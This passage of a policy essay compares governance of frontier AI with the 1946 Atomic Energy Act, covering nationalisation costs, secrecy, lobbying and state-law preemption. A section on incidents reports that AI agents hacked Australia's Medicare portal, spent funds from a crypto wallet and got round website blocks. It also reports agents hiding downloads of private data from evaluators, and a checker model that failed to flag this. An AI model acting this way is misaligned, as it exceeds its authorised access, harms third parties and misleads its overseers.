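The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Buyers usually pay more than the market price for control of a company. AI shares are also volatile, and Anthropic's value fell by about $250 billion between the opening and the close of its first day of trading. The $895.4 billion in computing commitments should not be added to the price, because investors already accounted for them in the share price. But a federal owner would have to pay for those commitments or negotiate its way out of them.

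If the government ran the companies for profit, it might eventually earn back the purchase price, since their sales are growing. A takeover for safety would cost taxpayers more overall, because slowing training or stopping sales of dangerous models would destroy much of the companies' value.

Narrower goals would cost the government much less, because compensation generally depends on what the owner loses. If the government copied a company's weights for its own use and the company kept selling access to everyone else, the company's loss might be small. The loss would be much larger if the government also made the company stop selling access. Ordinary regulation can be cheaper still, because the government usually owes nothing when a safety rule makes a business less profitable. Unlike in 1946, Congress therefore has a strong financial reason to prefer rules.

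Sanders's bill avoids the cost by calling the transfer a tax. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) argues that this label makes no difference. An income tax takes a share of what a company earns, whereas this bill would take half the company itself, including half the votes. The post compares this to seizing half of someone's house, and notes that the Supreme Court once ruled it a taking when New York made a landlord give up a small piece of roof for a cable box.

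Supporters can reply that Congress has broad power to tax and that courts rarely treat a tax as a taking. The bill calls the levy an excise, probably because the Constitution makes it very hard to tax property directly. But a single payment in voting shares, designed to transfer control, looks more like a taking than most taxes do. If the courts ruled that it was one, the government would owe about $7 trillion for a $7 trillion fund, and the public would at first gain only voting rights.

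### Would a takeover recreate 1946?

By the time Congress wrote the 1946 Act, the government already had the atomic plants and inventions. A commentary in Mint calls the Manhattan Project and the development of AI polar opposites because the government began and supervised the whole atomic enterprise. To reach a similar position with AI, the government would first have to acquire the companies, which would be the hard part.

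A president might try to take over frontier AI without Congress. In 1952, Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to take the mills without a law. The steel seizure differed from the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman had signed in 1946 without taking any operating plants from private owners.

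A president can do more if the companies consent. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* explains that almost no statute expressly lets agencies demand shares in return for grants or approvals, but several are worded broadly enough to allow it. The government got its Intel stake in return for money that Congress had set aside for chip factories. It approved a Japanese takeover of U.S. Steel after receiving a "golden share", which gives it a permanent say over certain decisions, such as moving jobs. Companies that agree to such deals are unlikely to sue, so courts may never rule on them.

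This works for small stakes in companies that need something from the government, but it would be much harder to use for control. Under the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, an agency may acquire a corporation to act as an agency only if another law specifically authorises it. The Supreme Court also expects clear authorisation from Congress before an agency makes decisions of vast economic importance, which would surely include buying the leading AI companies.

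A real takeover would probably need an act of Congress, with an appropriation of trillions of dollars or a tax that the companies would fight in court. The wartime Congress funded the bomb plants without knowing what they were, but Congress today would know it was buying two of the world's most valuable companies. Opponents of public ownership would only have to block the bill, because the companies would keep their models if it failed. That would not have worked in 1946, when the government already owned the bomb plants.

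Sanders cites Norway and Alaska as models for his fund, but critics of his plan have noticed the same difference there. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian policy group, replies that those governments built their funds from resources they already owned or controlled, Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

The government might get closer to its position in 1945 by paying for new models than by taking existing ones. Congress could fund large AI systems at the national laboratories and keep the weights, much as the government kept the inventions from its wartime research contracts. But the government would have to insist on keeping them, because federal policy since the 1980s has generally let contractors keep the inventions they make with public money. It would also own only one of several frontier programmes, and would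 compete with companies that pay researchers far more than a government salary.

### Who would control the owner?

Federal ownership would give whoever wins the next election control of a very powerful technology. The Volokh Conspiracy raises this objection with Sanders's supporters, asking whether they want Trump to control the AI industry. It argues that a government monopoly would make dangerous AI more dangerous by concentrating power in politicians and their allies, and that competition among Claude, ChatGPT and other products offers some protection. DeHaven adds that the government already buys from, taxes and investigates these companies, and could not do so neutrally if it owned part of them.

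The Pentagon dispute makes this worry concrete. Anthropic's contract barred mass surveillance, and the government had to argue, threaten and go to court over it. If it had owned the company, it could have removed the restriction with an internal order that the public might never have heard about. (The Pentagon's position was that it wanted only lawful uses, and existing law would still have applied.)

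Sanders replies that power over AI is already concentrated in fewer than a dozen rich, unelected men. His bill would also limit the president's control over the fund. Congress would supply a list of candidates for the seven commissioners, the Senate would have to confirm them, and no more than four could come from one party. The 1946 Act had similar safeguards, including limits on the president's power to dismiss commissioners.

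Those protections would be weaker today because the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to shield officials from dismissal. A president might be able to replace the commissioners with loyal ones. The atomic commission also ran weapons plants, which could not be used to read people's messages or do the work of civil servants. Advanced AI might be used for both, which would let a government rely less on the people who can now refuse its orders.

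The reply is most convincing as a criticism of the present arrangement, since private owners are not accountable to the public either. But it supports public oversight of several competing companies at least as well as it supports a single public owner.

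## What is secret about frontier AI, and from whom?

Before August 1945 the US government hid the fact that it was building an atomic bomb, how the bomb worked, and what it could do. Hiroshima revealed the project and the bomb's power, but much of how the bomb worked stayed secret, including implosion and most of the plutonium chemistry. The members of Congress who debated the McMahon bill therefore knew what an atomic bomb did to a city, but not how to make one or how many the country had.

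With frontier AI, the public knows more about how the technology works and less about what the newest versions can do.

| | Atomic bomb, early 1946 | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| That it exists | Public since Hiroshima | Public, with more than a billion weekly users |
| How it works | Basic physics public, weapon design and much of the production process secret | General methods public, model weights and the latest training methods secret |
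| What it can do | Public in outline, from two destroyed cities | Public for released products, mostly private for unreleased models, and partly unknown even to the developers |

### What the companies keep to themselves

Researchers publish much of the science behind frontier AI, universities teach the basic methods, and anyone can download models that are only months behind the best. Frontier AI companies hold back the weights of their leading models, the details of how they trained them, and the models they haven't released.

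AI companies keep weights and training methods secret mainly from rivals. Legislators can usually do without those details, as Congress did without plutonium chemistry in 1946. Unreleased models are a bigger problem for lawmakers, because a company can test and use one for months before outsiders learn what it can do. War on the Rocks mentions two recent cases in which Anthropic at first shared Claude Mythos 5 only with trusted users, who could use it to repair weaknesses in their software, and OpenAI delayed the release of its most advanced model. Both decisions look sensible, but each company was the main judge of how dangerous its own model was.

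The same article compares the heads of these companies with the US president, who alone can order a nuclear strike. Voters choose the president and Congress can impeach him, whereas the executives answer to investors. The comparison is loose, because releasing a model does harm only if someone misuses it or the model goes wrong. It fits control over information better, because Truman chose when to reveal the bomb in 1945 and a few executives now largely choose when to reveal what a new model can do. However, some American states and the European Union now require certain disclosures.

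### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI asked one of its agents, a model that carries out tasks by itself, about medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent was for internal use and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. It tried to get non-public data from a national health institute and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.

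OpenAI later told the Australian government that the agent, without using an account or password, had made the server carry out instructions sent through its public page. The agent read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

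The government took much longer to learn of the breach than the agent took to commit it. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the breach to 18 June (19 June in Australia) and OpenAI's discovery of it to 11 August, 54 days later. The company notified the government on 10 September, 30 days after discovering the breach and 84 days after it occurred.

OpenAI emailed an address where members of the public report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the government's own AI Safety Institute did not hear until nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, about fourteen weeks after it happened. He complained about OpenAI's delay, but also said investigators would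 ask why government systems had failed to detect the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

During the war, most members of Congress did not know what the Army was building at Hanford, but the president and the secretary of war did. In the Medicare case, nobody in the Australian government knew what had happened on one of its computers, while a foreign company had a record of it. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email. By then OpenAI's security team had known about the incident for about three weeks, though Altman may not have.

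Ministers also relied on incomplete early information. In September Marles said the agent's contact with the health institute appeared "entirely normal", but the documents tabled in November record that the agent had tried to reach non-public data there.

On 10 November Albanese's government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. The third asks the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review creates no new duty, although some reports said it did. The government plans a bill for 2027, and until then the companies decide whether to tell Australia about such incidents. The government has not published the review's findings, so it too is keeping some information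 about the breach secret.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome mandatory reporting, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. They have reasons to welcome it, since a company that admits a problem voluntarily looks worse than a rival that stays silent, and the government is expected to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties.

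A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within three days of finding it, Australia would have heard on 14 August, 57 days after the event instead of 84. To shorten the 54 days before OpenAI found the breach, the law would also have to make companies look for such incidents.

### What turned up later

The Medicare breach was one of many incidents. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also made unexpected use of Census Bureau data and two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. It said they had reached only public information. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that Transluce, an outside research lab, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a simple hack on a Department of Education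 website and failed. Transluce also found activity aimed at the Justice and Commerce departments and at websites in five states, but could not clearly trace all of it to OpenAI.

By October, OpenAI's public list had grown to 19 incidents, most from May or June, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. Four of the 19 were new to the public, and OpenAI had found three of those only in August or September. One agent found someone's cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it. Another entered an organisation's internal system while looking for public information, downloaded 147,451 rows of private data, and left this out of its report to the evaluators. A third was blocked from a government website, but got round the controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds.

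OpenAI had assigned another model to check the hospital task. That model marked some answers right and others wrong but did not consistently flag the unauthorised behaviour. Similarly, Anthropic found that its own models had attacked outside companies on three occasions. Daalder recounts that it found this only because it went through its logs after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had breached Hugging Face, an AI platform, in July.

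The companies' advantage over governments is therefore easy to overstate. They have records of billions of test and training runs but may not know what those records contain. Groves, by contrast, knew in 1945 what his plants produced. If a government had demanded full disclosure from an AI company in July 2026, the company's honest answer would have left out most of these incidents.

Transluce's work shows that outsiders can discover some things without the company's help, because an agent that uses the internet leaves traces there. They can't do this when a model misbehaves entirely inside the company's own systems.

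### What a billion users do to a bill

Senators in 1945 had to learn about atomic energy from scientists or the Army, but senators today can use frontier models themselves, as can voters. Direct experience gives legislators some protection against exaggerated claims, both from companies selling products and from critics who say the products don't work.

However, it is a poor guide to the risks that most worry governments. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters sees a released model with its safeguards on. The agent in the Medicare breach was an internal one without safeguards, which nobody outside OpenAI could have tried. The public also sees a product's successes every day but learns of its failures in batches, months late, when a company publishes them.

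Users also have something to lose, whereas no household depended on plutonium in 1946. War on the Rocks notes that AI companies need rapid, widespread distribution to make money, and many people now rely on their products for work or study. Olson would have expected these users to stay quiet, since each has only a small stake. But a company can reach all of them at once and let them lobby with almost no effort.

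The video app TikTok tried to rally its users in March 2024, when Congress was considering a bill to force its Chinese owner to sell it or face a ban. It used a notice in the app to urge American users to call their representatives, and callers flooded congressional offices. The House committee approved the bill 50 to 0 the same day, and the full House passed it six days later. Some members took the calls as proof that the app had too much influence. One case can't establish how AI users would behave, but it suggests that a large and angry public does not always stop a bill, particularly if members see the company as a security threat.

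The users' stake also depends on what a bill restricts. They lose much less when it delays a model they have never seen than when it withdraws one they already use, even if the delayed model would have been better. Congress had a similar advantage in 1946, when it banned private ownership of fissionable material that nobody was yet selling. Unreleased AI models are politically easier to restrict than released ones because they are secret, but that secrecy also leaves legislators with less evidence that they should restrict them.

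### Proposals to classify AI research

If some AI research is dangerous, Congress could try to make it a state secret. Mark and Scher (2025) examine this idea in *Governing AI R&D*, using the Atomic Energy Act's Restricted Data category as a model. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could escape human control. The paper compares chips to fissionable material and new training algorithms to nuclear science. A federal agency would decide which kinds of research to classify, no matter who did the research. Anyone who published classified research would face penalties like those for leaking other classified information.

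No agency has the authority to do this now, so Congress would have to grant it. The First Amendment's protection of speech is the harder obstacle. A rule that stops people from publishing something, instead of punishing them afterwards, is a prior restraint, and courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of proof. Mark and Scher read that case as allowing a prior restraint only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

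They think the First Amendment would protect some parts of AI better than others. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged export rules that kept him from freely publishing an encryption program. The courts sided with him because programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas. But the appeals court did not extend this to object code, which only machines read. The ruling isn't binding today, but by the same reasoning the First Amendment probably protects a paper on a new training algorithm and probably doesn't protect a file of model weights, since people don't exchange ideas by reading trillions of numbers.

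A company already has commercial reasons to hide its best training methods, so the government would mainly need classification to restrict researchers who want to publish. Those researchers have the strongest free speech claim against it.

### The magazine and the hydrogen bomb

Courts have considered only once whether the government can suppress atomic information that a private person worked out independently. In 1950 the AEC avoided a court case by persuading *Scientific American* to change an article by the physicist Hans Bethe and burn 3,000 copies already printed. The one case came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly that sold about 40,000 copies, refused to change an article.

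The magazine had commissioned Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, to write about secrecy in the nuclear weapons industry. He worked out a description of the hydrogen bomb from public sources. The Department of Energy, which had taken over the weapons programme, argued that his description was still Restricted Data. On this view, atomic information is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment it exists, without any decision by an official.

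The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop the article. Judge Robert Warren held some hearings in public and others in private. Morland and the editors refused security clearances because clearances would have limited what they could say. Their lawyers accepted clearances and then could not tell their clients what they had heard. On 28 March Warren ordered the magazine not to publish, reasoning that wrongly ruling in its favour could contribute to nuclear war, which would end everyone's right to speak.

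The magazine appealed, but before a higher court ruled, a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter in September containing much the same information. The government dropped the case as pointless, and *The Progressive* published the article. Warren's order had held for less than six months. It is still the only ruling on whether the government can restrain publication of born-secret information, and it doesn't bind other courts.

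An AI case would be harder for the government to win. Warren knew what a hydrogen bomb does, but Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet shown that AI could cause comparable destruction. The incidents of 2026 give the government more to cite, but the theft of a list of hospital beds falls far short of irreparable damage to the nation, and none of the incidents shows that publishing a particular research paper would cause a disaster. The government might have a stronger case against a paper that explained how to use a model to build a biological weapon.

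Even if the government won in court, the secret could still get out. One letter was enough to defeat Warren's order, though private citizens still could not get the materials for a hydrogen bomb. Many more people know how to train a large model than knew how to make that bomb, they work for competing companies in several countries, and the necessary chips are on sale. Classification would also be slow if the agency had to follow normal rule-making. Mark and Scher put the time for White House review of a draft rule, public comment and review of the final version at up to 240 days, or up to 360 if a complex rule needs a longer comment period. In that time, the best downloadable models could overtake the method the agency wanted to classify. Mark and Scher recommend that Congress exempt the agency from these steps.

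Mark and Scher see fewer legal obstacles to licensing the release of models. The courts would probably accept a licensing system with clear standards, quick decisions and appeals to a judge, if the government had to justify each refusal. A national security rationale would also help. In 2010 the Supreme Court let the government ban people from teaching even peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that an attack was near. The public can't use a model's weights until a company releases them or sells access to them, so a licence could apply at that point and leave researchers free to publish.

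### Which effects of secrecy return?

Wartime secrecy kept private investors out of atomic energy until Congress had acted, but AI has had investors, customers and critics for years. No government department has a finished AI bill that only insiders have seen, whereas the War Department had one for atomic energy in 1945. Legislators can also question rival companies, academics and groups such as Transluce.

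But lawmakers still depend on the companies they may regulate for the most important facts. The companies have the best information on unreleased models, as the Army had on the bomb project, and they choose when most of it comes out. Their incentives make legislation harder than the Army's did. Groves and Patterson needed a law to keep the project running, so they had a reason to explain to Congress why the law was urgent. An AI company that expects a law to restrict it has a reason to say less, even if it supports reporting rules in principle.

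In 1946 Congress addressed its own lack of information by requiring the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy "fully and currently informed". This was easy to demand of a federal agency whose budget Congress controlled. Congress could impose a similar duty on AI companies without buying them, but each company would then have to report its own failures to the people who might punish it for them.

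## Who has a stake in AI law, and what has Congress done?

Congress wrote the Atomic Energy Act before anyone had an atomic power business to defend. A law on frontier AI would affect companies with hundreds of billions of dollars in contracts, along with their investors, customers and staff. By December 2026 Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI, but several states and the European Union had passed laws on AI. Legislation is evidently possible even when the technology is privately owned.

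### What each group could lose or gain

Suppose Congress required a federal licence for every new frontier model and let an agency pause training. The table lists the main effects on each group.

| Group | What a strict law could cost | What it could bring |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Delayed releases, lost sales and refused licences | Rules that also bind rivals, and perhaps fewer conflicting state laws |
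| Cloud and chip companies | Lower demand for computing, and losses on shares they own in developers | Less risk of a disaster that turns the public against the whole industry |
| Investors | Lower share prices | Some protection from an accident that ruins a company |
| Business customers | Higher prices and a longer wait for better models | Fewer AI-enabled break-ins and more reliable products |
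| Users | Slower improvement, or the loss of a product they rely on | Safer products |
| Workers | Jobs at AI companies and data centres | More time to adapt before AI can do their work |
| States | Their own AI laws, if Congress displaces them | Federal help with risks that cross state lines |

Financial interest is a poor guide to which side people take. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban the most powerful AI systems in September 2026, current employees of AI companies signed on to support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). AI company employees often own shares in their employers, so they could have lost their jobs and much of their wealth if the bill had passed.

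Business customers have mixed interests too. At a debate in December, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, said that inconsistent state rules would burden smaller businesses most and might drive some services out of certain states (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His argument supports uniform rules, though not necessarily weak ones.

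### Lobbying

American companies must report their spending on federal lobbying every quarter. From July to September 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record for the company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

The three companies' figures add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at about $7.5 million in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods. Those differences make the companies hard to compare, but they don't obviously explain why the group's total is higher, so the lower figure is safer. By the group's count, the three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it this year.

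Older technology companies spend more on lobbying. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter. That is slightly more than Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI reported together.

These amounts are tiny for such companies. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of the year, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which brings its total for the first nine months to $5.64 million. CzechCrunch's *OpenAI se topí ve ztrátách, Anthropic mu byznysově utíká* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue over those nine months was $33 billion, so it spent less than $2 on lobbying for every $10,000 it took in. The companies could spend far more if they thought it would help.

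The filings list the subjects each company lobbied on but not always its position. Anthropic's subjects included children's online safety, chip exports and a bill to make data-centre developers pay their electricity costs. OpenAI's included oversight of AI safety and antitrust protection for competitors that share information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Rival companies might need such protection to warn one another about dangerous behaviour in their models, but it could also shelter agreements that keep prices high.

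### Election money on both sides

Two networks of political groups spent most of the AI-related money in the November 2026 elections. The totals and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent backers | The investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other safety advocates |
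| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own figure |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Official filings show a similar balance, but with smaller totals. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* cites CNBC's tally of spending reported to the Federal Election Commission up to 20 October. Leading the Future had spent about $34 million on races for Congress, while groups that favoured stronger safeguards had spent $39 million. The two networks' own totals cover a longer period and probably include some spending that CNBC did not count.

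Election money went to both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, was therefore wrong about elections when he told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But much of the money for regulation also came from the AI industry, so the totals are weak evidence of what people outside the industry wanted.

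The success rates are hard to compare because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. Campaign-finance experts told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law and ran for Congress in a Manhattan primary in June. Public First's side spent about $15 million for him and Leading the Future about $8 million against him. He lost by 39 per cent to 35. Leading the Future's money may have helped defeat him, though Public First's side spent nearly twice as much. The victory cost Leading the Future a planned $25 million donation from Brockman, who dropped it after many OpenAI employees objected.

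Spending money to elect a candidate doesn't guarantee his support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million backing Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Still, NDTV Profit points out that access to legislators is especially useful to a group that wants to stop a bill, because either chamber or the president can block federal legislation.

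### Congress and the state laws

Congress has spent more effort on whether to override state AI laws than on writing its own. Such an override, called federal preemption, matters to companies because states have been introducing and passing many AI bills. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

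In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. On 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had just collapsed and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it. Still, opposition from the states contributed to the defeat, and seventeen Republican governors had objected to the moratorium.

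President Donald Trump then tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that existing federal law already displaces conflicting state rules such as Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

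Political pressure may have done more than these legal theories. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, then won a state Senate seat from a sitting Republican and plans to try again. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with one based mainly on notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department against the 2024 law.

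The next attempt in Congress offered some federal rules in exchange for preempting state laws. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House draft of 4 June that would have frozen state laws on AI development while requiring twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Labour unions and consumer advocates objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Twelve days later, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

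Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new duties on those developers regarding transparency about risk, outside audits and incident reports.

Trahan began rewriting that clause after the elections. Her outline of 19 November would let states have stricter rules than the federal ones, but not weaker ones. If federal law required companies to report a serious incident within fifteen days, a state could still require a report within three days, but federal law would override a thirty-day deadline. It would be harder to decide whether a state law was stricter if it set a shorter deadline but covered fewer incidents. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau,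 Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

### What the new Congress could pass

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They will be able to pass a bill in the House and set the Senate's agenda. But ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, so they will need at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoes the bill, they will need two-thirds of each chamber, which means about 31 more House members and 11 more senators than they have. These figures assume that every Democrat votes for the bill, though Leading the Future supported some of them.

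Congress can move quickly on narrower AI laws. The House passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it in May 2025, about four months after its sponsors reintroduced it. The act made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a request. Meta and other large platforms supported it, and it didn't restrict the development of frontier models.

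Members introduced at least 99 AI bills in the Congress that ends on 3 January 2027, according to a count that the Project On Government Oversight cites. Any that have not become law by then will lapse. Since October, members have also introduced a House resolution against bailing out AI companies if the AI boom collapses and started a bipartisan AI safety caucus with more than two dozen members, but neither imposes any duty on companies.

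Congress is most likely to pass a law restricting a powerful company in the area of chip exports. In late November the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding export controls to the annual defence bill, although Nvidia had lobbied for months to be allowed to sell advanced chips to China. A scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive had strengthened support for the controls. But the debate is largely about keeping chips from a foreign rival, and Congress could restrict these sales without limiting how American companies train their models.

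Some of the obstacles are inside Congress. Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it might take work away from their committees. Like the Army in 1946, these leaders have power to protect, although the panel would not take any property from them.

### A ban and a promise

The Sanders–Casar bill, unveiled on 23 September 2026, comes closer to the 1946 Act in reach than any other federal proposal. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and then require federal approval before companies deployed advanced systems. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved. In a statement reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New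 Federal Agency*, the sponsors compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

According to the statement, the bill defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a summary with a wider test, which covers systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The government could weigh plutonium, but a court might have to decide whether a model already on sale met that wider test.

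The bill would ban something that nobody yet sells, much as Congress did in 1946 when it banned private ownership of fissionable material. Unlike in 1946, investors have already put money into the hope of more powerful AI. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't. The bill targets that process, so it could destroy much of the company's value without affecting any product in use today.

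The bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, and Trump opposed its purpose. The day before, he had told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He seems to have been using "superintelligence" as a new name for AI in general.

Six days after the bill was unveiled, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta signed an accord at the White House. They promised internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and creates no legal penalty. It might still have some effect, because a broken public promise would give critics and investors something specific to complain about. It could also reduce pressure for a law by letting legislators say somebody has dealt with the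 problem.

### Do the companies want rules?

Private stakeholders don't always fight regulation. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026. Anthropic backed California's frontier AI law a year earlier, before the governor signed it. Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that the nonprofit doesn't spend the money on elections.

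One explanation is that some companies want rules because slowing down alone is commercially risky. If one developer spends an extra six months testing a model, a less careful rival may take its customers. A law that requires every developer to do the testing removes that disadvantage. Zvi Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus fits this explanation. He concludes that the company won't slow its progress unless the rest of the industry does too. Supporting regulation can also hurt a company. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Companies list almost every conceivable risk in such documents, but Anthropic had already lost its Pentagon business in a dispute over limits on the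 use of its models.

A less flattering explanation is that the companies want mild, uniform rules to keep out stricter ones. In August 2024 OpenAI supported a California bill on labelling AI-generated images and opposed another, SB 1047, that would have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. It argued that the federal government should handle such risks. Its call for national rules two years later is consistent with either explanation. Meanwhile its president was funding a network that wanted light regulation, although he gave the money personally and many of his employees objected.

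Companies' alternatives to a federal law matter as much as their sincerity. Suppose a developer wants rules with a strictness of 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and loses one unit of benefit for each point away from 2. If the strictest large states are at 5, and the developer loses one more unit because state rules differ, it loses 4 units without a federal law. It would therefore accept a single national standard as strict as 6. If Congress had frozen state laws at 0, the developer would lose only 2 units without a federal law, and it would accept nothing stricter than 4.

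These numbers are invented, but they show how state laws can make companies more willing to accept federal ones. The moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 would probably have made them less willing. The example also shows why Trahan's rewrite may reduce industry support for her bill. A federal floor at 4 would let the states at 5 keep their differing laws, so the developer's costs would stay the same.

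A better test of a company's motives is whether it supports a law that burdens it and doesn't displace state rules. Anthropic's support for the California law meets only the second condition. The bill was a state law with no promise of national uniformity, but it mostly required large developers to do things that Anthropic already did.

### Would public shares create new opponents?

Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, an opinion article in Common Dreams argued that the sale should wait until Congress had passed a licensing law for frontier AI. It warned that once tens of millions of households held the shares through pension and index funds, "a vast investor constituency" would fight any proposal to slow development.

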